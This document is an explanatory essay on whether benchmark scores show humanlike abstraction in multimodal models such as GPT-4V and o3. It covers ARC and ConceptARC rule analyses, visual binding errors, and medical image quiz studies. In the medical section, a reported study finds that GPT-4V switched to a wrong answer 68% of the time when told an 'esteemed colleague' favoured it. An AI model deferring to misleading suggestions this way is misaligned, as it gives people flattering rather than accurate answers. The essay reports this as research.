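People and GPT-4V worked on the same puzzles, but they had different practice and gave their answers in different ways. Such differences can decide the result of a comparison. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study in which people beat language models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

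Mitchell and colleagues tried a similar remedy by giving GPT-4V a solved example, and its score hardly changed. They accept that other prompts or ways of presenting the puzzles might have helped. *Assessing GPT4-V on Structured Reasoning Tasks* reports that GPT-4V's score on a sample of 80 ARC puzzles rose from 31.2% to 40.5% when it was told to list the relevant details of the picture before reasoning about them. That gain is uncertain with so few puzzles, and it is small beside the 70-point gap on the minimal items, so better prompting would probably have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

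### Reading the picture, finding the rule and writing the answer

To solve a grid puzzle from pictures, the model has to read the grids, find the rule and express the result. An error at any step results in a score of zero for that puzzle. A model could score 25% if it reads the grids and expresses the results perfectly but finds only a quarter of the rules. A model could also score 25% if it would find every rule but reads only a quarter of the puzzles correctly, or if it has an independent 63% chance of success at each step (0.63³ = 0.25).

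Mitchell and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4V stated the right rule but described the output grid wrongly. GPT-4V also couldn't reliably transcribe a grid, so the premise that its reasoning caused the failures is the weakest of the three.

Results on ARC also point to a problem with reading the images. In *Assessing GPT4-V on Structured Reasoning Tasks*, a separate image-reading model, InstructBlip, described the puzzles in words, and text-only GPT-4 worked from the descriptions. This scored 47.3% with one prompt and 51.2% with another, both higher than GPT-4V scored from the pictures with either of its prompts. In one failure, GPT-4V correctly worked out that some blocks had to line up with a blue block, but placed them one cell off.

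Text-only GPT-4 also fell well short of people, which gives Mitchell and colleagues a strong reply. The model received the grids as digits, so misreading images can't explain its failures.

Digits may make the puzzles harder for a model, which receives the grid row by row and has to work out which cells touch vertically, while a person sees the shape at once. But the format doesn't prevent a language model from solving most of the puzzles, since OpenAI's o3 later solved 77% of the regular items from digits. It may have been a greater obstacle for GPT-4.

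The evidence against humanlike abstraction in GPT-4V therefore comes more from the results of its text-only relative than from its own score. How much this matters depends on what "robust" means. GPT-4V clearly lacked a robust ability if that ability has to work on both text and pictures, but its score on pictures is weak evidence about whether it could find rules once it had read the grid correctly.

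### Crowded pictures and hurried people

Campbell and colleagues suggest that some of the reading errors may come from what cognitive scientists call the binding problem. To see a green square next to a red circle, a solver has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. People do this by attending to one object at a time. When they have to answer quickly, they sometimes mix up the features and report a red square that wasn't there.

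Campbell and colleagues tested GPT-4V and three other models on tasks that psychologists use to study such errors. In one, the models looked for a green circle among red circles, and always answered correctly, even with 50 red circles. In another, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, which requires combining colour and shape because no single feature marks the target. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell sharply as the number grew. People show a similar decline when they can't search object by object.

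The models also counted accurately up to about five objects and much less accurately with six or more, which is close to the limit for people who judge a number at a glance. They did best when all the objects had different colours and shapes and worst when the objects were identical, a difference that a simple limit on the number of objects would not produce.

In a third task, the models listed the objects in a scene. They made more errors when objects shared features in a way that made them easy to mix up. For example, a solver shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might report a yellow X.

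The resemblance to hurried people is only approximate. Campbell and colleagues took the human pattern from earlier experiments and didn't test new participants on these tasks. Many of those earlier experiments measured how long people took, while Campbell and colleagues measured the models' accuracy. The main charts also pool results from four models, so they describe GPT-4V less precisely than its separate results on the matching task do.

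When the researchers showed each pair of shapes for that task in a separate image, GPT-4V's score rose from 91% to 99%, and its accuracy at naming all the features in an item rose from 85% to 100%. Most of its errors on the combined picture therefore came from handling several objects at once rather than from an inability to compare relations. Similarly, in their early trials, Mitchell and colleagues got correct answers only when they gave GPT-4V one grid per image.

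But poor vision doesn't explain every failure. Google's Gemini Ultra 1.5 named all the features correctly in both versions but chose the right pair only 56% of the time from the combined picture and 60% from separate ones.

### The rules behind correct and incorrect grids

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (first posted 2025, revised 2026), Beger and colleagues assessed whether models found the rule separately from whether they produced the correct grid, using all 480 regular ConceptARC items. They asked three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, for both an output grid and the rule behind it. The table gives the share of correct grids on the first attempt, with the models set to medium reasoning effort.

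| Model | Text | Text, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People scored 73% from pictures. GPT-4o scored 14.6% on text and solved none of the picture items without Python.

Even with text, the format of the answers affected the scores. Claude often wrote its grids in a format other than the one requested, for example with brackets around the rows. Accepting those grids would have raised its score without Python from 60.2% to 72.5%. This large difference comes from formatting and does not measure the ability to abstract.

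The researchers then sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's makers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the solved pairs but relies on something else. A wrong rule doesn't fit the solved pairs.

The rule in one puzzle is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated that rule. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties using the numbers that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the solved pairs by coincidence but gave the wrong output for the test grid. On the same puzzle, o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which didn't fit the solved pairs.

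The next table covers correct grids only. The models worked from text and could use Python.

| Rule behind a correct grid | People | o3 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 74.0% | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
| Unintended | 3.2% | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% |
| Wrong | 4.1% | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| Could not be classified | 18.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Accuracy on text therefore overstates how often o3 found the intended abstraction. Across correct and incorrect grids, o3 gave the intended rule for about 57% of the items, 18 points below its accuracy. Claude also gave the intended rule for about 57%, although its accuracy was 20 points lower than o3's.

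With pictures, the models found the intended rule more often than they produced a correct grid.

| Model, pictures with Python | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Visual errors are the likely reason. Beger and colleagues found them in 49% of o3's picture answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. The models often got the grid size wrong, placed an object slightly off or confused a colour. Any of these errors can make the answer grid wrong even when the model can still work out the rule.

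These results make it plausible that GPT-4V's score also understated its ability to find rules, but they don't show by how much, because o3 is a far stronger model and nobody has published a similar count of GPT-4V's rules on ConceptARC. Even o3 missed the intended rule on 60% of the picture items, so allowing for faulty output closes only part of the gap.

### How firm the rule results are

Each figure in these tables comes from a single run. To check how much the models varied between runs, Beger and colleagues ran each model three times, without Python, on the text versions of the three test grids from the first puzzle for each concept, 48 items in all.

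| | o3 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grids, average of three runs | 74.3% | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Intended rules, average of three runs | 59.9% | 56.1% | 59.0% |
| Items with the same class of rule in all three runs | 54.3% | 56.4% | 54.2% |

The overall share of each class of rule was stable between runs, but the class for a given item changed nearly half the time. One run can therefore show roughly how often a model relies on unintended rules, but not whether it "understands" a particular puzzle. Some of the changes may come from the marking, since pairs of annotators agreed on 85% of rules when four of them independently classified the same 192. The researchers didn't repeat the picture condition, so the stability of those results is unknown.

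The human data have larger gaps. Moskvichev and colleagues collected rules only from people who solved the puzzle, so nobody knows how many people found the right rule and then miscoloured a cell. Nearly a fifth of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving these out raises the share of unintended or wrong rules from 7% to 9%. If all of them were unintended or wrong, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since people who write a vague explanation have often understood the puzzle, but the exact size of the difference between people and o3 is uncertain.

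The format also differed, since people saw pictures while the 27% for o3 comes from digits. People who saw only digits might use numerical shortcuts too, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that this has not been tested. The format probably isn't the whole explanation, because 30% of o3's correct grids from pictures also came with unintended or wrong rules. But o3 could use Python to turn the pictures into numbers, so the two conditions are not completely separate.

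In a preliminary experiment, the researchers replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "@". A newer model, GPT-5.2, scored 63% instead of 77% in one run and 67% instead of 81% in another. The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, so the model evidently relied on the digits in some way. It may have used numerical shortcuts or become familiar with the format in training, or the symbols may be harder for it to process.

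### Whether an unintended rule is a failure

Millière and Rathkopf warn against assuming that a model lacks competence whenever its method differs from a human's. A model can add if it gets sums right by a general procedure, even an unusual one, but not if it has memorized a long list of sums, because it will fail on any sum that isn't on the list. By this standard, an unintended rule counts against a model only if it works in fewer cases than the intended one.

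Beger and colleagues' figures suggest that a model is more likely to produce the correct grid when it finds the intended rule. When o3 gave an intended rule for a text item, its grid was correct about 96% of the time. When it gave an unintended rule that also fitted every solved pair, its grid was correct only about 55% of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 95% and 54%. Unintended rules may be more common on hard puzzles, which would explain some of the difference, but many of them clearly failed on the next grid.

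Other unintended rules pass every test in ConceptARC. In one puzzle, the solver has to identify the shape at the bottom of an overlapping pile. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. A covered shape has missing cells, so this rule worked on the solved pairs and would have worked on all the puzzle's test grids. It would fail if the top shape had many gaps of its own. A rule like this lowers accuracy only if the test includes such a grid, which is a reason to write more test grids for each puzzle.

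Whether these rules matter also depends on what the score is used to show. Someone who only wants correct grids can accept any rule that works. But ARC's supporters have used high scores as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and for that claim it matters that a model solved a puzzle about objects by comparing arbitrary colour codes.

### A high score that depended on the text

Inferring ability from a high score requires the same premises. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s online quiz, the Image Challenge, readers see a medical image and choose among five answers. Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, tested GPT-4V on 945 of the quiz's cases. The model scored 63% and the quiz's respondents averaged 49%, which might suggest that GPT-4V was better at reading medical images.

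Many cases also include text about the patient, so the researchers tested the model with each part alone.

| What GPT-4V received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image and text | 63% |
| Text only | 48% |
| Image only | 37% |
| Guessing | 20% |

With the text alone, GPT-4V did about as well as people who had both the text and the picture. One question mentions that someone shone ultraviolet light on a rash. GPT-4V chose erythrasma without seeing the picture, because that infection is known for glowing red under such light. Only 28% of respondents got the question right.

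Adding the image to the text still raised the score by 15 points, but the model's advantage over the respondents depended on how much text there was. GPT-4V did worse than the respondents when the question was little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and overtook them as the questions grew longer. The respondents did no better with long questions than with short ones. The 63% therefore measures both image reading and medical knowledge, in proportions that depend on the choice of cases.

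Buckley and colleagues also tested misleading text on the 348 cases that GPT-4V had solved from the image alone. They added a note that an "esteemed colleague" favoured one of the wrong answers. The model then chose the colleague's answer 68% of the time and the correct one 27% of the time. Since the researchers had selected cases that the model got right once, it would probably have missed some on a second attempt even without the note, but random variation wouldn't lead it to the suggested answer so often.

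GPT-4V's high score is less likely to come from having seen the cases in training, because it scored 89% on 35 cases published after its training data ended, compared with 79% on cases from the preceding five years. The newer cases tend to have more text, so the higher score doesn't show that the model was better at unfamiliar images.

In *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, GPT-4V correctly answered 76 of 98 clinical questions (78%) from the text alone, and adding the images did not improve its score. Using the patient history in the text is good medical practice, but the score is not evidence that the model can interpret the images.

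### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Testing the text and image separately shows what the model needed to answer, but not whether its reasoning was sound. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-4V's reasoning on 207 recent Image Challenge cases. They asked GPT-4V to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties and then checked the model's explanations against the official ones.

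GPT-4V got 81.6% right and the physicians 77.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With reference material, the physicians scored 95.2%. They are a much stronger comparison group than the quiz's ordinary respondents.

Of GPT-4V's 169 correct answers, 60 (35.5%) had at least one flaw in the explanation. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed syphilis but didn't recognize that two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, had the same cause.

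The exact share depends on who marked the explanations. In the main analysis, only one physician checked each explanation. When additional physicians marked 34 of the cases, agreement on the image descriptions was moderate (kappa = 0.47). Physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more flaws, so less expert markers may have missed some.

Faulty reasoning was also common outside medicine. In *Assessing GPT4-V on Structured Reasoning Tasks*, GPT-4V's reasoning was correct on 51% to 58% of the MathVista and ARC items.

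A flawed explanation doesn't prove that the model reached its answer by a flawed route, because the explanation is also part of the model's performance. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the model's own grid, and it did in more than 90% of cases. The rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles, but a model could still reach a grid in one way and describe it in another. People's explanations have the same weakness. Jin and colleagues did not examine the physicians' reasoning, so the 35.5% shows that GPT-4V's correct answers often came with mistakes, but not that this happened more often than it does with doctors.
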